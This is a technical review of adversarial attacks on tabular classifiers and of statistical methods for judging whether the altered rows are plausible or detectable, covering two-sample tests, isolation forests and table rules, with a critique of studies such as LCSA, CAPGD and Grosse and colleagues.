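TabAttackBench examines the trade-off by correlating success rates with measures such as outlier rate. The correlation between success and outlier rate is 0.28 for FGSM, 0.22 for BIM, 0.43 for PGD, 0.22 for Carlini–Wagner and −0.21 for DeepFool. For random noise it is 0.36, higher than for every attack except PGD. Random noise isn't designed to fool a model, so its correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets, such as how often the models are wrong and how readily the test flags a row. The same differences could produce much of the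 correlation for the attacks.

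## Testing a whole batch of rows instead of one row at a time

An outlier rate counts rows that were each judged separately, so it can miss a change that is small in every row but common to all of them. A two-sample test checks whether a set of clean rows and a set of adversarial rows could have come from the same distribution. The plausibility checks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues include minimum and maximum bounds and the distance to the nearest training row, both of which apply to one row at a time. Twelve of the 53 studies in the review reported norms without commenting on what they meant for plausibility.

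### Four ways to compare two sets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one column at a time. For each value, it computes the shares of clean and altered rows at or below that value. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Unordered categories need a different measure. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on watermarking synthetic tables, uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. If a researcher tests 30 independent columns at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%, so each column needs a stricter level.

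Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows and can therefore detect changes in how columns vary together. It relies on a kernel k, a similarity score that in the usual Gaussian version is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are random clean rows, Y and Y′ are random altered rows, and E is an average. If the two sets have the same distribution, rows are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. The kernel's width determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common width is the median distance between all pairs of rows (*A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data*, 2021).

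Energy distance uses distances instead of similarities:

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) notes that the energy distance between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. To find how large MMD or energy distance gets by chance, software can pool the two sets of rows, split the pool at random thousands of times and recompute the statistic each time.

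The fourth method trains a classifier to tell clean rows from altered ones and measures its accuracy on held-out rows. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) examines this method in detail. With sets of equal size, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, and 100% means the sets hardly overlap. A poor classifier can miss a real difference. In one demonstration in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), a neural network trained on only a few rows scored 50% on two different distributions.

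### A shift that no single row reveals

This example uses one normally distributed, z-scored column, with 500 clean rows and altered versions of 500 other rows. At the 5% level, the KS test rejects if its statistic exceeds 1.358 × √(2/500), or about 0.086. The table gives each statistic's value for the underlying distributions, before sampling noise. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and the table's last column is the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

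| Change to the column | Rows flagged one at a time | KS | MMD² | Energy distance | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Every row up by 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 59.9% |
| A random half up by 0.5, the rest down by 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 52.9% |
| Every value halved | 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 66.1% |

If every row moves up by half a standard deviation, 60% of the clean rows but only 40% of the altered ones lie below 0.25. The KS test detects this easily, though a row that went from 0.3 to 0.8 looks ordinary by itself.

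If half the rows move up and half move down, the gap shrinks to 0.03. Chance alone usually produces a gap of about 0.05 between two samples of this size, so the test usually misses the change. The critical value would fall to 0.03 only with about 4,400 rows in each set. The classifier does no better, since it needs an accuracy of about 53.7% on 500 held-out rows for a significant result. Comparing variances is more likely to detect the change, because the variance rises from 1 to 1.25 and a ratio above 1.19 is significant for samples like these.

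Real attacks can produce similar cancellation. Against logistic regression, FGSM moves a column one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, and pooling the classes can hide much of the shift. Testing each class separately avoids this cancellation. With 250 rows in each set, the critical value rises to 0.12, still well below 0.20.

### What a 0% outlier rate shows

Halving every value moves the rows towards the centre, so the outlier rate falls to almost zero. The KS statistic, however, is 0.16, nearly twice the critical value. The outlier rates of 0% to 0.5% for FGSM and PGD on Electricity and PenDigits therefore show that almost none of the altered rows crossed the outlier test's limit, but the altered rows as a group could still differ from clean ones.

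For their own attack, He, Stevens and colleagues do compare whole sets, but only by eye. They plot clean and adversarial latent codes with t-SNE, which draws similar points close together on a flat map, and take the near-perfect overlap as confirmation that the distributions agree. Such a plot has no error rate, and it could miss the shift that the KS test detects easily, because two bell curves half a standard deviation apart still share 80% of their area.

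A batch test can also reject rows that are individually plausible. If an attack gave everyone in the Adult dataset one extra dollar of capital gain, the KS statistic for that column would be about 0.92 (the share of people who have no gain), because the statistic depends on the order of the values, not the distances between them. The test would reject the batch even though a capital gain of one dollar is plausible.

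Batch tests also don't always detect more than row tests. Suppose someone shuffles the arm spans in the earlier table of heights and arm spans, where the correlation was 0.95. Each column still holds the same values, so a KS test on either column finds no difference. The Mahalanobis test, using the original covariance matrix, would flag about 60% of the rows.

Successful attacks tend to start from rows near the decision boundary, which may already differ from clean rows as a whole. If a study compares only its successful adversarial rows with all clean rows, it can't separate that existing difference from the effect of the attack. Comparing the original versions of those rows with the same clean set would show how much of the difference existed before the attack.

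### Malware and blood samples in 2017

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied MMD to two tables, DREBIN and MicroRNA, and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. DREBIN describes 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The researchers cut its yes/no columns from 545,333 to 955. MicroRNA has five numeric gene-expression columns for 3,966 blood-serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients.

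One argument for testing a batch is that adversarial rows must follow a different distribution from the training rows of their class, since the model would otherwise classify them correctly. This argument doesn't hold when the classes are pooled. In a balanced table with two classes, an attack that made each class look exactly like the other would make every prediction wrong but leave the distribution of the pooled rows unchanged.

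The test used a Gaussian kernel, a 5% significance level, and 10,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate how the test statistic varies by chance. Grosse and colleagues ran it 200 times for each batch size, on randomly chosen rows, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 runs. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at the 5% level.

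Besides FGSM, they used three attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few influential columns, one after another. The second pushes a row across the straight boundary of a support vector machine (SVM), and the third changes the columns that send a row to a different leaf of a decision tree. These are the batch sizes needed for confident detection:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
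|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Some of these detections are less impressive than they look. FGSM used a budget of 0.6 on DREBIN, which puts fractions into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such rows are easy to spot. A simple check for fractions would catch each row individually, while MMD needed a batch of 50. The JSMA result on DREBIN is more informative, because that attack changed only about two of the 955 columns per row. It may have changed the same few columns in many rows, which would make the change visible across a batch.

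The decision-tree attack on MNIST changed one pixel per image on average. The MMD between its adversarial examples and the training data was 0.100, compared with 0.105 for unaltered test images, so the test could not detect the attack. FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.275 produced an MMD of 0.603.

Running the test within each class reduced some of the batch sizes needed. On MicroRNA, the test needed 10 rows instead of 50 for FGSM. The paper's text recommends comparing adversarial rows with clean rows of the class the model wrongly predicted. But in its table, comparisons with the original class needed the same number of rows or fewer in every case.

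Detection is harder when a batch also contains clean rows. In the KS example, if only a tenth of the 500 rows moved up, the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02. Grosse and colleagues found the same effect with MMD and could offset it with larger batches.

Their test can't identify which rows in a batch are adversarial. They also tried it on single rows, along with some simple outlier detectors, but many of these methods worked poorly with so many columns. So they trained models with an extra output class for adversarial rows. A neural network with this class misclassified only 0.7% of MicroRNA rows attacked at the largest budget, but a logistic regression with it still misclassified 87.2%. On DREBIN, the extra class gave no protection against FGSM, but it raised the average number of columns JSMA had to change from 2.3 to 5.8.

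Later researchers doubted that such detectors are reliable. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test Is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao et al. attributed the failures of MMD to how earlier studies had applied it.

### Tabular studies from 2025 and 2026

*USAD* (2026) still treats the detection of adversarial examples as a two-sample problem. Work on tabular data has mostly compared distributions without a formal test. Silva and colleagues plot the categories of one feature, the state of a network connection, before and after an attack. The version of the attack without table constraints produced values as high as 247,739 for this feature, which are clearly wrong even without a statistical test.

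Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a credit-scoring network with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.05 on standardised columns. The paper reports that KS and two other measures show a difference between clean and attacked columns, but it doesn't give their values. The KS figures in its results table measure how well the model's scores separate the two classes. In a normally distributed column, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations produces a KS gap of only 0.02, and each set would need about 9,300 rows for a gap that small to reach the critical value. In a column with many identical values, the same shift could produce a very large gap. Without the KS values and the number of rows, readers can't tell which happened.

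Two studies by overlapping teams of physicists explain why comparing one column at a time isn't enough. Both measure changes in a column with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. For scale, shifting a normally distributed column by half a standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.17.

In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied six datasets, including intensive-care records and Australian weather. Their attack changed the single-column distributions by an average distance of around 0.01 on the two particle-physics tables and between 0.01 and 0.1 on the weather data. LowProFool, which they ran for comparison, typically changed these distributions by two to ten times as much. However, the correlations between columns disappeared entirely when their attack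 altered every column.

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, produced adversarial rows that also kept the correlations nearly intact. On a 30-column table of simulated Higgs boson events, an average of 89% of rows changed the model's prediction over ten runs, and the Jensen–Shannon distance stayed below 0.02 in all runs but one. On a second, 87-column physics table, 67.5% of rows changed the prediction, with an average distance of 0.045. The team set no significance threshold for these distances and judged the match partly by looking at the plots.

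A second network could still tell clean rows from adversarial ones. Bechtle and colleagues trained it on both kinds and tested it on adversarial rows from other runs. On the Higgs data, only 5% to 8% of rows both fooled the original model and went undetected by the second network, compared with about 70% that fooled the model in a similar test without the second network. The two sets must therefore differ in ways that single columns and pairwise correlations don't capture, such as nonlinear relationships among several columns.

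The second network also flagged some clean rows as adversarial. On the 87-column table, it flagged some of the same clean rows in two, three or four of the ten runs, more often than chance would explain, so some real rows apparently resemble adversarial ones.

Bechtle and colleagues also built a two-column example, with one class in a round cluster and the other in a ring around it. The second network correctly identified 56.8% of adversarial rows and 78.8% of clean ones, which is 68% accuracy with equal numbers of each. In a two-sample test, this is strong evidence that the two groups differ, even with only 100 held-out rows, where any accuracy above about 58% is significant. The network is unreliable for judging a single row, since it misses 43% of the adversarial rows and wrongly flags 21% of the clean ones.

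## An independent anomaly detector and a model of how columns depend on each other

Zhou and colleagues at the technology company Ant Group designed an attack, LCSA, to account for which columns depend on which, as tax bracket depends on income. It uses a model of these dependencies and has a second budget that limits how much less likely a row may become. To test LCSA, the autoencoder attack by He, Stevens and colleagues, and five other attacks, they also used an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that none of the attacks uses.

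Others had already objected to attacks that change columns in isolation. *Where and How to Attack?* gives the example of a bank customer whose income can't change without affecting the debt-to-income ratio. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) picked out five dependent columns in a table of intensive-care patients and used a regression model to recompute them after each change. This requires someone to know which columns are dependent, and it doesn't work if those columns also depend on each other. LCSA tries to learn all the dependencies from the data.

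### A table as a set of equations

A structural causal model has one equation for each column. The equation computes the column's value from its parents, which are the columns that influence it directly, and some random noise:

x_j = f_j(parents of x_j, noise_j)

We can draw each influence as an arrow from a parent column to a child column, and the arrows must not form a loop. The probability of a whole row is then the product of each column's probability given its parents. The likelihood score is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum over columns. A higher score means a less likely row.

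A numeric column adds (x_j − f_j)² / 2σ_j² to the score, where f_j is the value predicted from its parents and σ_j is the usual size of the prediction error. A categorical column adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its value. This adds 0.02 if the probability is 98% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

Suppose height is the parent in the earlier example, where height and arm span have a correlation of 0.95. In z-scores, the predicted arm span is 0.95 times the height, with a usual error of 0.31. A row with both values at 0.5 scores 0.13, and changing the arm span to −0.5 raises the score to 5.0. These scores are exactly half the squared Mahalanobis distances calculated earlier (0.26 and 10), which is always the case when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

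Reversing the arrow so that arm span is the parent doesn't change the scores, because P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b) for any two columns a and b. An income of $20,000 in the top tax bracket is impossible whichever column comes first, and an accurate undirected model of the data would also rule it out. If the autoencoder attack produces such a row, its model of the data is inaccurate, but not necessarily because it lacks arrows.

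The direction of dependence between columns can still help in practice. Income determines the bracket by a simple rule, while the incomes within a bracket have a wide, uneven distribution that a bell curve fits badly. The direction also determines which other columns should change when an attack alters one.

### A budget for lost likelihood

The second budget, gamma (γ), limits how much the score may rise between the original row and the altered one. Zhou and colleagues set it from the training rows' scores. In their main results γ is 0.5, so the score may rise by up to the median training score. The epsilon budget, also 0.5, applies separately to columns scaled from 0 to 1.

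This γ allows a larger change than it may seem to. In a table of 28 numeric columns with linear equations and Gaussian noise, the median squared Mahalanobis distance is about 27. A typical row could double that to about 55 within the budget, which is above the 95% threshold of 41.3. Lowering γ to 0.1 wouldn't help much, because γ would then select the 10th percentile of the scores, which with 63 such columns is still about four-fifths of the median.

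The published results fit this calculation. They use robust accuracy, the share of rows that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, and count an altered row that exceeds a budget as a failed attack. On URL, a table of web addresses for detecting phishing, LCSA left an average robust accuracy of 10.0% across five neural networks. Lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised this only to 14.5%, but lowering epsilon from 0.5 to 0.1 raised it to 48.2%. (With both at 0.1, it was 62.1% according to the paper's heat map, although the accompanying text says 25.4%.)

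In another experiment, 56% to 74% of the adversarial rows produced by a version of PGD that ignored the arrows stayed within the likelihood budget, depending on the table. So the budget excludes some implausible rows, but it isn't a strict test.

### How a change spreads

LCSA passes a change in one column on to the columns that depend on it. Suppose a person's height is 1.0 and their arm span is 1.2, which is 0.25 above the value predicted from the height. If the attack raises the height to 1.5, the arm span rises by 0.475 to 1.675, still 0.25 above the prediction. The score rises because the new height is less common, but the arm span's contribution to the score stays the same. The attack can also adjust the arm span separately, which does change that contribution.

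The attack takes 20 gradient steps. The first four optimise only for fooling the model, and the remaining 16 also penalise any excess over the likelihood budget. LCSA then picks the most probable category in each categorical column and discards the row if it exceeds the likelihood budget or no longer fools the model.

### A test with known equations

On real tables nobody knows the true equations, so Zhou and colleagues also made four synthetic tables with four numeric columns and 10,000 rows each. In the table called "chain", x₁ is a random number between 0 and 2, and the other columns follow from it with a little noise:

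x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁, x₄ = tanh(x₃)

The structural consistency error measures how far an altered row departs from the true equations, averaged over its columns. These are the results at an l2 budget of 0.5:

| Table | PGD: robust accuracy | PGD: error | Autoencoder: robust accuracy | Autoencoder: error | LCSA: robust accuracy | LCSA: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 12.5% | 1.42 | 14.9% | 1.28 | 13.9% | 0.14 |
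| Collider (two columns influence a third) | 25.4% | 2.15 | 27.1% | 1.92 | 16.2% | 0.11 |
| Confounder (one column influences two others) | 18.6% | 1.92 | 20.9% | 1.78 | 16.7% | 0.08 |
| Cyclic (the influences form a loop) | 22.4% | 2.06 | 25.1% | 1.92 | 15.3% | 0.64 |

LCSA's errors are at most about a tenth of the other methods', except on the cyclic table, which violates the model's assumption that dependencies contain no loops. Some advantage was expected because PGD and the autoencoder attack were not set up to follow the equations. But LCSA had to learn the equations from the data, and the test shows that it did so well enough to follow them on small, simple tables.

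Some of the altered rows may not have really fooled the classifier. In the chain table, a row belongs to class 1 if x₃ + log(x₂ + 1) is at most 1. If an alteration follows the equations and moves a row across this limit, the row's true class changes, so a model that then changes its prediction is correct. The study would still count this as a successful attack, because it compares the prediction with the original class.

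The low robust accuracy on this table is also puzzling. The true class changes at an x₁ of about 0.24, and half the rows start at 1 or above. Moving those rows to the boundary while following the equations would take an l2 change of at least 0.66, which is over the budget. Yet LCSA left only 13.9% of rows correctly classified, so the classifier must have been wrong about many rows far from the true boundary. The results table doesn't list the classifier's accuracy before the attack.

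### Missing and reversed arrows

Zhou and colleagues tested how much LCSA depends on a correct model by removing or reversing some of its arrows. With 40% of the arrows removed, robust accuracy on the confounder table was still only 29.5%. The attack was more sensitive to missing arrows on the chain table.

With reversed arrows, robust accuracy on the confounder table stayed below 35%, but the structural consistency error rose to 9.2, more than a hundred times LCSA's normal error on this table and almost five times PGD's. The paper presents the result as evidence of robustness, which is true of the attack's ability to fool the classifier but not of the plausibility of its rows. With the wrong arrows, LCSA can produce rows that are much less consistent than those from PGD, which uses no arrows.

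On real tables, LCSA has to infer the arrows from observations alone, and both directions can fit the data equally well, as with height and arm span. The method trains ten models on random subsets of the rows and keeps the strongest 10% of the possible connections in each. For a table of 28 columns, this means about 78 arrows per model, regardless of how many real influences there are. Using ten models reduces the effect of chance, but they could all get the same direction wrong, and the likelihood score would not reveal it.

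### How an isolation forest scores a row

An isolation forest, which doesn't need equations or a covariance matrix, consists of many trees, each built from a random subset of the rows. For each tree, the algorithm picks a random column and splits the rows into two groups at a random value between that column's lowest and highest values. It then splits each group the same way until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual rows tend to end up alone after few splits.

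*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the average number of cuts needed to isolate a value in a single column. Take five people aged 35, 38, 39, 41 and 90. The first cut has a 49/55 (89%) chance of falling between 41 and 90, which would isolate the 90-year-old. By the formula, isolating the 90-year-old takes 1.1 cuts on average, and isolating the 39-year-old takes 3.7.

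Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the standard score as

s(x) = 2^(−E(h) / c(n))

Here E(h) is the row's average depth over all trees, and c(n) is a typical depth for a tree built from n rows. For 256 rows c(n) is about 10.2, so a row with an average depth of 10.2 scores 0.5 and one with an average depth of 5 scores 0.71. A higher score means the row is more anomalous.

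### Why the forest and the Mahalanobis test can disagree

Each cut uses only one column, so a forest can miss a row whose values are ordinary separately but unusual together. Hariri and colleagues show this with data along a wavy line, where a point between two crests gets a low anomaly score even though it is off the line. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes the same limitation. According to *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), isolating rows with one-column cuts can take many splits when columns depend on each other in complex ways.

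Another example by Hariri and colleagues has two round clusters, centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1. The points (5, 5), midway between the clusters, and (0, 0) are both in empty space. The Mahalanobis distance of (5, 5) is zero, while the squared distance of (0, 0) is 50, far above the threshold. The forest is likely to rank the two points in the opposite order. It scores (0, 0) as fairly normal because 0 is a common value in both columns, whereas 5 is rare in both.

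The two tests also treat rare values in wide tables differently. In the earlier example of 50 yes/no columns, a single rare "yes" was enough for the Mahalanobis test to flag a row. A tree responds to that value only if one of its cuts uses that column. By default, scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a common implementation, builds 100 trees, each at most eight cuts deep, so it checks at most 800 columns for any one row. The Malware table in the study has 24,222 columns, so a forest with these settings would leave at least 96% of them unused when it scores a program.

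An isolation forest is still a sensible general-purpose detector. In *RIFT* (2026), it did about as well as a newer method on the smaller tables of a standard benchmark. Its average AUC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal row, was 0.756. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023), it came close to the top on tables whose anomalies are far from the rest of the data.

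It isn't the best choice for testing a claim about dependence, though. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, made artificial anomalies by removing the dependence between columns, and the best detector for these used the distance to a row's nearest neighbours. Such a detector would test more directly whether LCSA preserves the dependence between columns.

### What the forest flagged

Zhou and colleagues trained one forest per table on clean rows only. They then gave it the successful adversarial rows from all five neural networks: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. Besides URL and Malware, the tables were LCLD (loans), CTU (network traffic) and WiDS (intensive-care patients). The table below shows the percentage of rows flagged. It includes CaFA, an attack that searches the data for rules and tries to obey them:

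| Dataset | Columns | PGD | Autoencoder attack | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 63 | 70.2 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 19.4 |
| LCLD | 28 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| CTU | 756 | 98.3 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 52.9 |
| WiDS | 186 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 75.4 | 55.3 | 39.7 | 23.2 |

LCSA has the lowest outlier rate on every table. CaFA, which doesn't use a causal model, achieves about half to three-quarters of LCSA's improvement over PGD. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the rest comes from the arrows in the causal model, because LCSA also differs from CaFA in its likelihood budget and its handling of categories.

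The autoencoder attack does worse here than in the study that introduced it, and on LCLD and WiDS the forest flags it slightly more often than PGD. URL appears to be the same phishing data that He, Stevens and colleagues used, with the same 11,430 rows. They measured outlier rates in the attack's own latent space and found 100% for PGD and 8% to 18% for the autoencoder attack. With the forest, the gap on URL is 22 percentage points. This fits the concern that the original test favoured the autoencoder attack, although the two studies also used different models, encodings and budgets.

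### The missing clean rate

Neither Zhou and colleagues' paper nor its appendix reports how many unaltered rows the forest flags or which threshold was used. In scikit-learn, the contamination setting determines the threshold. If it is 0.1, the forest flags 10% of the training rows. That was the default before version 0.22, and at that setting LCSA's rate of 10.3% on LCLD would be about the same as the rate for unaltered rows. The current default flags rows that score above 0.5, and the share of unaltered rows above that score varies from table to table.

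On CTU, even the clean rate for the whole table could be a misleading baseline. The attacks there alter malicious connections, which make up only 0.7% of the table, to pass as normal. The forest might flag many of these connections before any attack, since they are rare and may look unusual. The best baseline would be the outlier rate for the same rows before the attack.

Itzhakev and colleagues set the threshold more carefully, matching their forest's contamination setting to another detector's false-alarm rate so that both flagged a similar share of clean rows. They also trained a separate forest for each class and checked each adversarial row against the forest for the class the model had assigned it. A single forest for the whole table could miss a slightly altered loan application that looks normal among all applications but odd among the approved ones.

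### Pooling five models

The forest results combine successful rows from all five networks, so models that are easier to fool contribute more rows. On CTU, PGD lowered TabNet's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and didn't lower that of the other four models, so its outlier rate of 98.3% must come from very few rows. LCSA's rate of 52.9% comes from many more rows, but VIME and TabNet account for about 93% of them. On WiDS, TabNet accounts for about 77% of PGD's successes but only 43% of LCSA's. Differences between attacks may therefore partly reflect which models they fooled.

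It helps to include the failed attacks, as IDSR does. The next table multiplies the average loss of accuracy over the five models by the share of successful rows that the forest did not flag. The result estimates how many of all attacked rows fooled a model and passed the forest, if both sets of results use the same rows and the same definition of success:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost (points): PGD / autoencoder / LCSA | Fooled the model and passed the forest: PGD / autoencoder / LCSA |
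|---|---|---|
| URL | 40.7 / 46.5 / 83.4 | 12% / 24% / 67% |
| LCLD | 31.4 / 36.8 / 55.9 | 13% / 15% / 50% |
| CTU | 0.0 / 0.3 / 35.8 | 0% / 0.1% / 17% |
| WiDS | 13.6 / 15.4 / 36.4 | 1% / 1% / 24% |
| Malware | 0.5 / 3.1 / 6.2 | 0.1% / 1.4% / 4.8% |

LCSA's advantage is larger on this measure than in the flagged rates alone. A missing baseline can't explain the advantage, because the same forest scored every attack on a given table. LCSA's outlier rate on Malware was 23.2%, but even LCSA rarely succeeded on that table.

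### Transfer to boosted trees

LCSA needs gradients, so it can't attack boosted trees directly. Zhou and colleagues created adversarial rows for TabNet on URL and tested them on two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM:

| Attack | XGBoost accuracy | LightGBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| CaFA | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder attack | 49.4% | 52.8% |
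| MOEVA (an evolutionary search) | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| LCSA | 32.4% | 35.1% |

They suggest that trees learn rules about combinations of columns, so a coordinated change is more likely to reach a region with many training rows of the other class. This is plausible, but LCSA also fooled TabNet far more often than PGD did, so it had more successful rows to transfer. Relative to its effect on TabNet, the autoencoder attack transferred better than LCSA. It lowered TabNet's accuracy by 53 percentage points and XGBoost's by 48, compared with 87 and 65 for LCSA. The ratio of the two drops is only a rough guide to transfer, because MOEVA lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 60 points and TabNet's by only 26, so some of its rows must have fooled XGBoost without counting as successes against TabNet.

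## Rows that break the rules of the table

Outlier rates describe how unusual a row is, but some adversarial rows couldn't exist. For example, the hostname of a phishing site can't be longer than the web address that contains it. A row that breaks this rule may fool the model, but nobody could build the site it describes. Many researchers therefore think a study should check whether rows obey the table's rules before checking whether they are plausible, and several groups count only valid rows as successes.

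### Rules written as formulas

In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, worked with four kinds of rule. Some columns can't change, each column has a minimum and a maximum, each has a type (such as whole number or category), and some columns depend on others. These are examples from their datasets:

| Data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Credit | The loan runs for 36 or 60 months |
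| Credit | Open accounts ≤ total accounts |
| Credit | Records per month = records ÷ months |
| Phishing | Length of hostname ≤ length of web address |
| Phishing | If "http" occurs in the address, so does a slash |
| Network traffic | A packet has at most 1,500 bytes |

An attack that ignores the rules will almost always break an equation between columns. In a made-up example, a loan applicant has 6 records over 120 months, so the ratio is 0.05. The three columns range from 0 to 20, 0 to 400 and 0 to 1. An FGSM step of 0.1 after min-max scaling could raise the values to 8 records, 160 months and a ratio of 0.15, when the correct ratio is still 0.05.

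Inequalities are easier to satisfy. If a hostname takes up 15 of the 100 characters in an address, it can grow by ten characters while the address shrinks by ten, and the row stays valid. If the address has only 24 characters, the same change breaks the rule by making the hostname longer than the address.

Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty, which is zero for a row that obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the first two credit rules together, the penalty is

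min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A 40-month loan to someone with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6.

### Scoring only valid rows

Constrained PGD (CPGD), a 2022 attack, subtracts these penalties from the loss that PGD maximizes. The 2024 paper introduced a stronger version, CAPGD, which also repairs the row at every step. If a rule sets a column equal to a formula, CAPGD overwrites the column with the formula's value, so the applicant's ratio would return from 0.15 to 0.05. CAPGD also starts from two points, the original row and a random one within the budget, and halves its step size when progress stalls. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search, on the rows where CAPGD failed.

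Simonetto and colleagues attacked only rows that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing sites and rejected loans, with an l2 budget of 0.5. They measured robust accuracy and counted every invalid row as correctly classified. For each dataset, this table shows the model on which CAA did best, in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
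| URL (phishing) | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| LCLD (loans) | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CTU (network traffic) | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| WiDS (intensive care) | TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 5.3 |

LowProFool, which ignores rules between columns, lowered accuracy in only one of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, by 0.3 percentage points. It had fooled a neural network on most rows in its own study, but the score there ignored such rules. CAPGD and CAA show that the rules don't protect the models in the table, though someone who had run only LowProFool and CPGD might have concluded that they do.

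Robust accuracy counts an attack as failed whether it produced an invalid row or a valid row that didn't fool the model. A high score can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack can't satisfy the rules. For example, in the preprint *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) ran MOEVA against an RLN network on CTU, a dataset with 360 rules. The network kept 94.0% accuracy when the attack ran for 100 generations of 100 candidates each, but only 1.0% when it ran for 200 generations of 200 candidates.

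An attack's implementation can matter just as much. The preprint reports that CPGD cut the RLN network's accuracy on URL from 94.4% to 21.7%, while the 2024 paper reports 92.8% after CPGD. Both studies started from the same accuracy and used the same budget and number of steps. They must have run different versions of CPGD, so its poor results in the 2024 paper are weak evidence about constrained gradient attacks in general.

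In the preprint's tests on LCLD, MOEVA's rows satisfied seven of the nine rules at least 97% of the time, but satisfied the other two, both equations, only 32% and 8% of the time. The gradient attacks, which repair equations directly, satisfied both every time. Attackers who knew neither the rules nor the target model, and built their rows on a substitute model, never succeeded.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy extended the same scoring to more than 200 models and added a malware dataset. They required public, real-world data with a two-class task and known relationships between columns, and only five datasets qualified. The LCSA attack was later tested on the same five. Among models with standard training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. A bank that tested its models only with attacks that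 ignore the rules could easily choose one that does poorly against attacks that obey them.

They also report that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are. This is surprising, because an unconstrained attack can produce every row that a constrained one can, and more, so with a perfect search it would fool the model at least as often. If it fools the model less often, either its search was weaker or the score excluded its invalid rows.

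### Rules from the data and rules from the network

Someone has to write the rules, and a short list may leave many out. TabularBench has seven rules for the 24,222 columns of its malware dataset, so a row could obey all seven and still describe an impossible program.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) finds rules automatically by searching the data for combinations of values that never or rarely occur. The rules can compare two rows, for instance to exclude customers with the same postcode but different cities. The attack first changes each column in a way that suits its type. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions, to make the row obey the rules. One of the paper's examples of an impossible row is a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

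Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules by its soundness (whether impossible rows break it) and its completeness (whether genuine rows obey it). Stricter rules catch more impossible rows but also reject more genuine ones, especially if the rules come from a small sample.

Earlier researchers combined attacks with rules found by an older method, had little success, and concluded that rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of rules with their own attack, and the share of rows that both fooled the model and obeyed the rules rose from at most 60.0% to 87.6%.

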